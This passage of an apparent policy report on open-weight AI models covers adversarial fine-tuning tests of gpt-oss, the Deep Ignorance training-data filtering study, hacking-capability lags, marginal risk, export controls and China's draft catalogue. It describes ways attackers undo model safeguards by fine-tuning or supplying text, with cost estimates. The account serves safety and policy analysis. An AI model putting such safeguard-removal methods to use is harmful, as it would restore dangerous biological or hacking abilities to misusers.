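They compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's three other biology tests. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528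 with web access.

The hacking training achieved little. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably expose an intruder on a live network.

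OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models. If anything, the comparison overstated gpt-oss's relative risk, because the researchers did not retrain the rival models in the same way. It therefore does not show how dangerous those rivals could become. The team's training examples also included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and better tools or more training on biology texts might have produced a more capable model.

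Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI set its own standard without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's study was therefore more careful than usual, but it applies to one model from August 2025. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, o3 scores about 147, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model Moonshot published in April 2026, scores about 152. A developer that wanted the same reassurance about a current model would have to repeat the study and compare the model with something other than o3.

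### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. This approach has produced the most durable safeguard so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in what the researchers had removed from the training text.

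The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small AI model rechecked some of them and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

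To measure dangerous knowledge safely, the team used questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Each question had four possible answers, but always choosing the longest got 46% right, so they removed questions a model could answer without knowing any biology.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps. The models still did poorly on the questions, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, which is useful for governments that want to adapt a model without undoing the filtering.

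But this was a small attack. It used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two H200 chips. At the $2 per chip-hour that Hyperstack paid for older chips, that would cost about $70. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run the attack could easily run a longer one. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing time, and note that the dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. That expense would stop many individuals but is much less of an obstacle for a government or a well-funded group.

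A model can also get the missing knowledge from text that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held when attackers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text. The researchers reply that a person who can find the text can read it without the model's help. That is fair when the text contains the answer, but a much stronger model might combine several papers or explain why an experiment had failed. The study cannot rule this out because it used small models and multiple-choice questions.

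Results from larger models are mixed. OpenAI filtered dangerous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and halved several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did as well on biology tests as a comparable closed model whose biology data had not been halved. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filtering may matter a lot, and developers rarely publish them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer method, which removes individual word fragments and leaves the rest of the document. The paper finds that this method loses less of the useful knowledge and works better as models grow, but warns that very large models might learn from the few dangerous passages a filter misses.

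Filtering is also much better suited to biology than to hacking. A model without detailed knowledge of virology can still be useful to most people. But finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem. A government that wants an open-weight model to defend its networks would not want the developer to remove that skill.

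### How far open-weight models lag behind

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. During this time, defenders can prepare while a provider can still monitor the people using the most capable models. AISI measured the lag in hacking ability by giving both kinds of model the same tests and finding which older closed model each open-weight model resembled.

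One set of AISI's tests had 70 short tasks, ranging from puzzles for technically minded beginners to problems that usually require ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, four months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on the 32-step network attack that it later gave Kimi K3, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November on this test, a lag of just under seven months. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. Its internal tests through most of 2025 had found lags of six to ten months.

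Epoch AI measures general capability instead, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, most of them public. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of about three months since January 2023, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its May 2026 update put the average at four months. For every day since January, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which no closed model had been clearly better. When Epoch excluded near-ties and required the open model to score higher, the average rose to six months.

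| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General capability, average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability, average | 4 months, or 6 without near-ties |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

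The estimates differ partly because they measure different skills and use different tests. A model can catch up at answering questions before it can carry out a long attack without losing track. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which CAISI used for part of its evaluation. Epoch also leaves out closed models without enough public results, so it can miss the strongest ones.

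Timing also affects the estimates. AISI compares release dates, while Epoch's daily average includes the months in which an open-weight model ages before the next one appears. This should make Epoch's figure larger than AISI's, but it isn't, probably in large part because Epoch treats near-ties generously and uses public tests. *How far behind are open models* instead records when a closed model first passed a given score and when an open one followed. It assigns Kimi K2.5 a ten-month gap at one score, even though the model was less than ten months behind when it was released.

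Four to seven months is a reasonable working figure for how far open-weight models lagged closed ones at hacking in mid-2026, but it is not a forecast. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had measured, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It did not predict when open-weight models would match them, and Kimi K3 had not matched them in July. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on a test of exploits for 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, while Kimi K3 was far behind and could not reach the hardest levels.

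An ability can also become much cheaper once it reaches open-weight models, which the delay does not reflect. One full run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Attackers who wait several months may then be able to afford many more attempts for the same money. The delay also limits how much time a developer can gain by giving defenders early access.

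### The marginal-risk test

Someone can do harm with almost any useful technology, so the fact that an open-weight model could help a criminal does not settle whether a company should publish it. Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, web searches and older tools. Their test has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
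2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their test of marginal risk to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left something out. Some showed, for example, that a model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but they did not examine whether the same information was already online. In their own analysis of two threats, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight image models had made these much easier to produce and the harm was already happening. They judged the marginal risk from automatic detection of software flaws to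 be low, since hackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the models too.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Refusals and later patches did not prevent this, and the people who modified the models shared them with others.

The second conclusion assumed, as Kapoor and colleagues stated, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are harder to rely on in 2026. Selected defenders get the best closed models first, but the June order cut off defenders outside the United States. GLM-5.2 completed, on average, the first 11 steps of a simulated network attack on its own, which the tools of 2024 did not do. AISI's simulated networks have no staff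 watching for intruders, so its results do not show that open-weight models have made real attacks more common. They do mean that the 2024 finding is no longer good evidence that the risk is low.

The evidence on biology is less clear. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Since then, OpenAI has treated one of its closed models as "High" risk in biology, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. However, Kapoor and colleagues argued that information may not be the main barrier to such an attack. If so, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which Petropoulos and colleagues recommend, might prevent more harm than withholding a model.

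The test can also fail over successive releases. Bengio and colleagues warn that each new model raises the baseline for the next, so a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable total. Scores on Epoch's index show how this could happen. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.6 in November 2025, DeepSeek V3.2 146.5 in December, Kimi K2.5 148.2 in January and Kimi K2.6 151.6 in April. Each score was within the margin of error of the one before, but the total increase was six points in under six months, about three-quarters of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Although the index measures general ability rather than danger, a developer comparing each model's biology score only with the previous one could miss a large total increase in the same way.

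Wallace and colleagues saw this problem in their own study and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. That requires a limit that stays fixed regardless of what competitors publish, and proposals for tiered release try to set one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot show how much harm will follow, because others will keep fine-tuning the model. Kapoor and colleagues did not intend their test to be used alone to decide releases, since it does not weigh the benefits of publishing a model against the risks.

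### What openness offers in return

Safety research is the benefit of open weights with the best evidence. The *Deep Ignorance* team published its models so that others could study how filtering changes them internally, and the *TamperBench* experiments required access to weights. AISI researchers also use open-weight models for some of their work. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. For some questions, though, researchers also need the training data, which developers often withhold. Much of this research also used models well behind the frontier, so it supports publishing some capable models more than publishing every new one.

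Defenders also benefit from running a model privately on their own machines. A hospital, for example, can search its software for flaws without showing the code to a foreign company. It is less clear whether defenders gain more from open weights than attackers do, because AISI's tests measure what models can do, not who benefits from them.

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, the human rights campaigner Alex Gladstein (2026) argues that a dissident planning a protest cannot safely use ChatGPT or Claude, because the provider can read the requests and a government can demand them. His two years of helping activists use AI are good evidence that they find it valuable. But he concedes that models small enough for a phone cannot yet run the personal assistants that activists need. The privacy that protects activists also prevents a provider from noticing someone planning an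 attack.

Open weights do reduce the concentration of power to some extent. Kapoor and colleagues point out that one company decides what a closed model may say to everyone, while others can modify an open-weight model and set different rules. Competition among hosting companies also makes it harder for a developer to overcharge. But Kapoor and colleagues agree with Widder, Whittaker and West that open weights do little to reduce a few companies' control of computing power.

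Hedlin argues that if the United States banned open-weight models, the rest of the world would use Chinese ones, possibly with weaker safeguards. He wants the American government to pay for safer open-weight models and share the methods with China. Such a programme could improve the models that most people download, but it would need safeguards that still work after the weights are published. The closest researchers have come so far is a safeguard for biological knowledge in small models.

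## Limits on the spread of model weights

Few safeguards still work once a model's weights are published, so a government worried about a dangerous model may try to stop the weights from spreading. The usual tool is export control, which requires a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments built the system for things like machine tools and missile parts, and it works fairly well for closed models but badly for published ones.

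### How export control works on a closed model

The US Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items. A company that wants to export one applies for a licence and names the recipient and the intended use, and officials can approve, refuse or attach conditions. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States also legally counts as an export, which is how the June 2026 order could cover Anthropic's own employees. The department can also act without the list by writing to a company to say that a particular product now requires a licence. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the June order as a directive of this kind.

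A closed model suits this system because one company holds the weights, knows where the copies are and can check who receives one. Selling a private copy to a foreign ministry would clearly be an export. API access is harder to classify because the customer receives text while the weights stay on the provider's servers. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not in itself subject to its export rules. The June order nevertheless treated use of a hosted model as an export. Anthropic complied and the government lifted the order within three weeks, which left the legal question open.

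Publishing model weights takes them outside export controls in two ways. American export rules do not cover most technology that is "published", meaning that anyone can get it and pass it on, and posting a file on a public website is enough. Licensing is also impractical, because a licence needs a named recipient and a published file has none. A Just Security article against blanket bans on software exports argues that controls would oblige developers of open models to check their customers, and that a model people can get only after such a check is no longer open.

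The government could change the legal exemption. The rules already control some encryption software, and files that let a machine produce gun parts, even after someone posts them online. If the department treated weights the same way, it could punish an American developer who published without a licence. It still could not get the files back, and it would have little power over a company that publishes from Beijing.

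### The American record

American policy on published weights changed little between 2024 and early 2026, despite a change of president. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict publication for the time being. It thought there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's report, says that rival states could use American weights to strengthen their armies and intelligence services, but that available weights could also improve cooperation with allies and win new partners among developing countries. NTIA also warned that American policy might prompt other states to restrict open systems and divide the internet further.

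In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with closed models. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, created a new category on the control list for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The category also covered some weights that foreign companies had trained on advanced American chips. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rule broadly excluded models whose weights are public, which left most open development outside it. The Commerce Department judged that, for the moment, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

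The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since restricting an American model would have made little sense if anyone could download a better one. But this meant that a Chinese company could have freed American closed models from control by releasing a stronger open-weight model, so the rule's reach depended partly on decisions by the United States' rivals.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and has not replaced it, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Jamestown Foundation, 2026). In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised a supportive environment for open models. Petropoulos and colleagues note that Washington now sees geostrategic value in advanced open-weight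 models.

Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling model weights. That is too broad after the June order, but it is fair for weights already published. The government's strictest limits therefore apply to models whose providers could already monitor users and shut off the service.

### Where controls can still reach

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Several stages of a model's life cycle involve a company that a government can give orders to.

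| Point of control | Who must comply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chipmakers and their dealers | Does nothing about finished weights |
| Rented computing | Cloud companies | Customers can hide behind others or rent elsewhere |
| Training data and model outputs | Data sellers and API providers | Misuse can look like ordinary business |
| The moment before publication | The developer | Binds only developers at home |
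| Hosting and downloads | Cloud companies and repositories | Private copies remain |

The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The limits have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. The chip shortage delays new models, but it is also one of the main reasons Chinese companies publish weights. Limiting chips, the first point of control in the table, therefore makes the later controls harder to maintain.

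A company barred from buying chips can often rent them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on remote access by Chinese companies, which CNAS examines in *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*. Dagher (2026) reports in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms also sell training data to Chinese labs that use it to build their models. Dagher thinks the government could stop these sales under existing law. A data sale is easier to police than a download because it has a contract and a known buyer.

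Governments have the most control before publication, while the weights are still on the developer's machines. At that point a government can demand tests, impose a delay or refuse permission. Beijing can impose these measures on Moonshot, but Washington cannot. The China scholar Graham Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

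Once the files are public, regulators can act only on the companies that host them. These companies matter somewhat because the leading models are so large. A senior engineer at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to run such models on a threatening scale, and the one country that has it, the United States, already has better models. But a criminal gang could afford the $64 an hour that it cost Hyperstack to run Kimi K3. Identity checks on cloud customers might catch careless criminals who use the largest models, but smaller models can run on machines that cloud companies don't monitor.

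### China's draft catalogue

China, which produces the strongest open-weight models, now proposes to control some of them. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The revision would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power (商务部, 2026). It would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26. The details below come from the commerce ministry's answers to journalists, in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), and from the draft's annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through item by item.

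| Technology | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or with at least 2 trillion parameters, or in the world's top ten | Restricted |
| Advanced agent systems, for example with at least 60 agents working at once | Restricted |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Restricted |
| Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators | Restricted |
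| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited |
| Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited |
| New open-source releases | Automatic licence |
| Use through an API, website or app, and light versions on a user's device | Outside the controls on models |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the catalogue |

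A model needs to meet only one of the three tests in the first row. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, passes the second. The rule of thumb for training compute shows why the drafters may have wanted more than one test. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so its main training run would reach the compute threshold after:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is 160 trillion tokens, more than nine times as many as Apertus 1.5 was trained on. A rule based on compute alone might well miss the largest open-weight model in the world. A developer can easily avoid a rule based on parameters by stopping at 1.9 trillion. The ranking test would catch such a model if it was good enough, but the annex refers to mainstream public evaluations at the time of export, so a model could be restricted in March and unrestricted in September because better ones had overtaken it.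 On the Artificial Analysis index of October 2026, American models took the first six places, so Chinese models could hold at most four of the top ten.

The ministry justifies the AI controls on security grounds, saying it wants AI to stay under human control and is concerned that criminals or other non-state groups could use some of these technologies to attack infrastructure. It also says that the revision is routine and does not target any country. But it promises a licence for open-source releases almost as soon as the company files the form, and the conditions it has described do not include a safety test. The list of prohibited items might still stop the release of a model built to write malicious software, but the exporter initially decides whether its technology is on the list. It is less clear whether the list covers a general model that happens to be good at hacking.

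Chinese legal scholars have proposed stricter limits. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers at a roundtable held in May by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and the most sensitive technology would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon. The October draft resembles Chen's proposal in dividing technology into free, restricted and prohibited categories, but for open releases it omits the security assessment, the step meant to address safety.

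Part of the draft already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting a listed technology, and this duty lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected deal value. These requirements suit a sale to a named customer better than an upload that anyone can download, but at least one company has interpreted the duty as covering open releases. Token Runner reports that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. Registration does not require approval. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is also above the 2 trillion line, appeared on Hugging Face on 5 November, less than three weeks after the duty began.

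Public comments closed on 15 November. When Token Runner checked on 28 October, the ministries had published neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue, and the final text could still change how China treats open releases. The October draft was mild compared with the limits discussed in July, when, according to Reuters reporting repeated by AsiaOne, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

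In June, Washington restricted foreigners' use of a hosted model. The Chinese draft would instead leave hosted use alone and control the transfer of the technology. This approach is more sensible for safety, because a provider can still monitor API customers and cut them off, but the exception for open-source releases removes much of the benefit.

### Why supplier states hesitate

China's computing shortage gives it several reasons to let companies publish model weights. A company with few chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model, as Webster notes, and publishing the weights lets other companies do some of the serving. Developers abroad also improve the models for free. Cheung and Wang add that published weights give Chinese chipmakers models to design their chips for. This matters because Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of NVIDIA's. Investment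 is also much lower in China, where the biggest technology companies put less than $40 billion into AI in 2025, compared with at least $350 billion from the four biggest in America.

Influence is the other large motive. At a September press conference given by Zhang Li, an assistant commerce minister, the ministry put worldwide downloads of Chinese models at more than 10 billion, according to 羊城派's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Downloads overstate use, as the Apertus figures showed, but the government evidently values them enough to announce them. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin, whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards and rules as well, which he calls "using technology to carry rules".

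Companies release model weights for commercial reasons, which may not last. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that his company kept its main model closed until DeepSeek's success showed that openness brought fame and, eventually, paying customers. He added that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API, so openness was the only way into the American market. ByteDance, by contrast, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max while its managers and engineers reportedly argued about revenue.

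Webster doubts that the Communist Party will end open releases once dissidents start to use them. Chinese platforms check users' identities and watch what they post, so someone who used a private model to organise a protest would still have to reach people through a monitored network. He thinks a cyber threat to China itself is more likely to change officials' minds. In that case, Beijing's decision to restrict releases would depend on the same cyber capability that worries London and Washington.

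American companies argue for openness in terms of national leadership. In July 2026, after officials had raised the possibility of restricting Chinese models, NVIDIA organised an open letter defending open weights. The letter, also published by Microsoft (2026), says that history will judge American leadership by whether the country builds a "strong, open ecosystem" and not by any single frontier model. It also uses the vocabulary of the governments discussed earlier, crediting shared software with the "institutional sovereignty" of American engineers and entrepreneurs. Sharma reports in Lawfare that more than 230 companies and organisations signed the letter in addition to NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta.

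*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had drawn attention, and that Anthropic did not sign. Masnick accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while seeking to outlaw whatever makes open models useful. Anthropic has never published a model's weights and gains if customers distrust companies that do. The signatories also have commercial interests. NVIDIA sells the chips on which people run downloaded models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on, so free models raise demand for what both companies sell.

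Brookings argues that new restrictions on American open-weight developers would be the greatest threat to the country's lead in AI. This is a strong claim, given that American companies lead with closed models and the best open-weight models are already Chinese. It is more persuasive as an argument about who supplies the rest of the world with models.

### Whether restraint only moves users to a rival

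Schiffer (2026), in Just Security, argues that most governments, universities and small companies will never be able to build a frontier model, and many cannot afford to rely on closed ones, so they will build on open models whatever Washington does. Shutting down American open-weight development, Schiffer argues, would probably not slow China and would send these users to Chinese models.

The argument that banning open weights would do little for safety is largely right for the United States, because the best downloadable models are already Chinese. An American ban on American open weights would leave those models on the internet, so attackers would lose nothing important. Most of the users who switched to them would be lawful. The argument would be weaker if American open-weight models became the world's best, because the same ban would then do more for safety.

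The argument is also weak for the most capable closed models, because no rival has published an equivalent. Someone who could not get Mythos 5 in July had to use a less dangerous tool, which was the purpose of limiting access. R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether closing off one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. The June order did some of each, because other models could still reach the flaws in the Amazon report but could not do everything else that Mythos 5 could.

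Control over ease of access can be quite valuable for a few months, though R Street treats it as minor. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind at hacking, so a supplier that withholds a new model gives software companies that long to fix the vulnerabilities the model can find.

Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models and most of the next best ones. If Beijing stopped all of them from publishing new frontier models, users would find no equal elsewhere, since Mistral is further behind and Meta has kept Muse Spark closed. Chinese restraint would therefore limit what people can download more than American restraint would. But China would lose the influence it gets from openness, so it also has the strongest reasons not to restrict publication.

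Much of the debate conflates two concerns. An American official may worry that Indonesia will build its public services on Qwen, or that a gang will use Qwen to attack a hospital. Publishing a better American model helps with the first concern because it gives Indonesia an alternative, but the gang could use that model too.

The argument assumes that the rival will not also hold back. A Lawfare commentary cites two weeks of events after the June order as evidence against this belief, which it calls one of two fallacies in American policy. The other is the idea that the United States will stay ahead by denying rivals its best models. China's draft catalogue gives the first criticism some support, since it shows that the government is at least willing to set up a system of controls. But the automatic licences show that Beijing is still far from using that system to restrict open releases.

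### Restricting Chinese models in the United States

The restrictions proposed by the United States in July 2026 were aimed at Chinese open-weight models already in use in the country. They arose from a dispute over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes them as retaliation for Chinese companies' alleged distillation of closed American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) takes this phrase as a sign that the case against Chinese models is really about trade.

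Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. It matters for limits on spread because a competitor can copy some of a closed model's ability through its API without obtaining the weights, and may then publish the resulting model for everyone. Providers have to stop this early by checking accounts that request suspiciously large numbers of answers. A ban on using a Chinese model trained this way would punish its developer, but the model would keep the abilities it had gained.

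Sharma reports that Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table" and that making companies liable for hosting Chinese models has also been raised. Cheung and Wang mention two more options from the July debate: banning models by country of origin and requiring products to disclose where their models come from.

Sanctions would affect models differently depending on their licences. A large cloud company needs an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3. If sanctions made that agreement illegal, the company would probably have to stop offering the model. A host needs no agreement to offer a model under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, so it could argue that it had no dealings with the developer. Making hosts liable would close this gap, and a careful company might then refuse to carry any Chinese model.

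None of this would remove the files from private machines. Defining which models are Chinese would be a more awkward problem for a ban. Developers have made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, by Cheung and Wang's count, and anyone can rename one. Abu Dhabi's K2-Think and a recent model from Singapore's national programme were both built on Qwen. Anyone drafting a ban would have to decide whether it covered the national models of these two partners of the United States. If it did not, a company could avoid the ban by using a foreign derivative.

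A ban on hosting could still work in part. Banks, hospitals and large cloud companies would obey it because they have a lot to lose. But the people most likely to ignore it are the people a safety rule is meant to stop. The ban would make more sense as a way to reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, or to keep weakly secured agents out of government offices, than as a way to prevent misuse.

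Some of the stated reasons for acting against Chinese AI have little to do with open weights. Anthropic fears that authoritarian governments will use powerful models to gain lasting military superiority or to repress people, and says it is "irrelevant" to that concern whether the models have open weights or whether American businesses use them. It thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army. Unlike a ban on downloads, limits on chips could affect such a model.

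Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that safety rules should still apply to them, because their ordinary use carries foreseeable risks, just as the use of closed models does. It would require developers to reduce these risks to an acceptable level. Like a ban, this requirement would be hard to enforce against foreign developers, because an American regulator can more easily punish a model's host than the company that trained it.

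### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment may also limit the government's power to forbid people to publish model weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that the same applies to weights, since researchers download and study them. A weakness of this argument is that nobody can read ideas from a list of 2.8 trillion numbers the way a programmer can from source code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would include First Amendment protections in any licensing scheme regardless.

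Courts are usually more suspicious of licensing than of punishment after publication, because licensing restrains a publisher in advance. They expect a licensing scheme to have clear criteria, a quick decision and access to a judge. The June order would have been a poor example to follow, since the government's letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern. But punishment comes too late when a release is irrevocable. A licensing rule would have a better chance in court if it applied only above a stated level of dangerous capability and set the regulator a deadline than if it let officials stop any release they disliked.

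Restrictions on foreign models also face a legal obstacle. The main American sanctions law bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that clause when they blocked an attempt to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Congress later passed a separate law against the app, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025, chiefly because of the data that TikTok collected about Americans. Masnick sees the campaign against Chinese models as a repeat of the one against TikTok. The government's case would be weaker on data collection, because a model on an American company's own server need not send data to China. The government would have to rely on other dangers, such as hidden behaviour in the weights, for which there is little public evidence.

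These limits apply to the American government. They would not stop the Chinese government from refusing a licence, or European governments from making rules under their own constitutions.

### What a ban would do to adopting states

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty. For a state that adopts these models, the effect on sovereignty depends a good deal on who imposes the ban and at what point.

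An American ban on using Chinese models would not apply to a ministry in Jakarta, which could keep running a copy on its own machines. Many governments, however, rent machines from American cloud companies, which might have to drop the model everywhere to be sure of complying. Washington could also pressure governments directly, as it did when Malaysia withdrew its announcement about DeepSeek within a day. A national model built on Qwen might become hard to sell to any company with American customers. States that own their hardware would be much less affected.

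A Chinese limit on publication would affect more national projects, though more slowly. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), CNAS reads the October draft as a possible shift in Beijing's attitude to openness. Models already public would stay outside the catalogue, so the five countries where CNAS found projects based on Qwen could keep their current models, but they could not count on a successor. The 14 national projects based on Llama already face this problem, and many of them might have chosen a Chinese model for the next version. If that option closed too, the main independent supplier would be Mistral, which *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* calls the closest thing to a frontier-class open-weight developer outside the United States and China.

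The loss would matter most to a cyber defence agency, which has to keep up with attackers. A limit on publication would at least stop criminals from downloading the new model too. The agency is worse off under a rule like the June order, which cuts off lawful foreign customers while similar abilities become public elsewhere.

The Chinese draft could work against a compromise in which a state accepts a private copy of a restricted model, and promises to guard it, in place of a public release. The draft treats installing such a model on machines abroad as an export that needs a licence. The ministry mentions automatic approval where a Chinese company uses its own overseas cloud or the risk is similarly controllable, but it has not promised this for a foreign government's data centre. An open-source release of the same model would get its licence automatically. Unless the final text changes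 this, a Chinese developer could find it easier to release the weights publicly than to give them to one government. The ministry does offer extra help to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July, and this may soften the rule for some adopting states.

Talk of a ban also affects what states do before any ban takes effect. The Chinese draft exempts models that are already public, and the American rules have never covered them, so a government can lawfully keep a copy it downloads today under both. Kimi K3's files fit on an ordinary hard disk. A government that expects China or the United States to cut off access can download the current models now and work out later whether it has the chips to run them.

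## Staged release and testing before release

Unlike export controls, which mainly restrict who may have a model, staged release mainly controls when it becomes available. Between stages, a developer can pause the release or withdraw access it has already given, but it can no longer do so once it publishes the weights.

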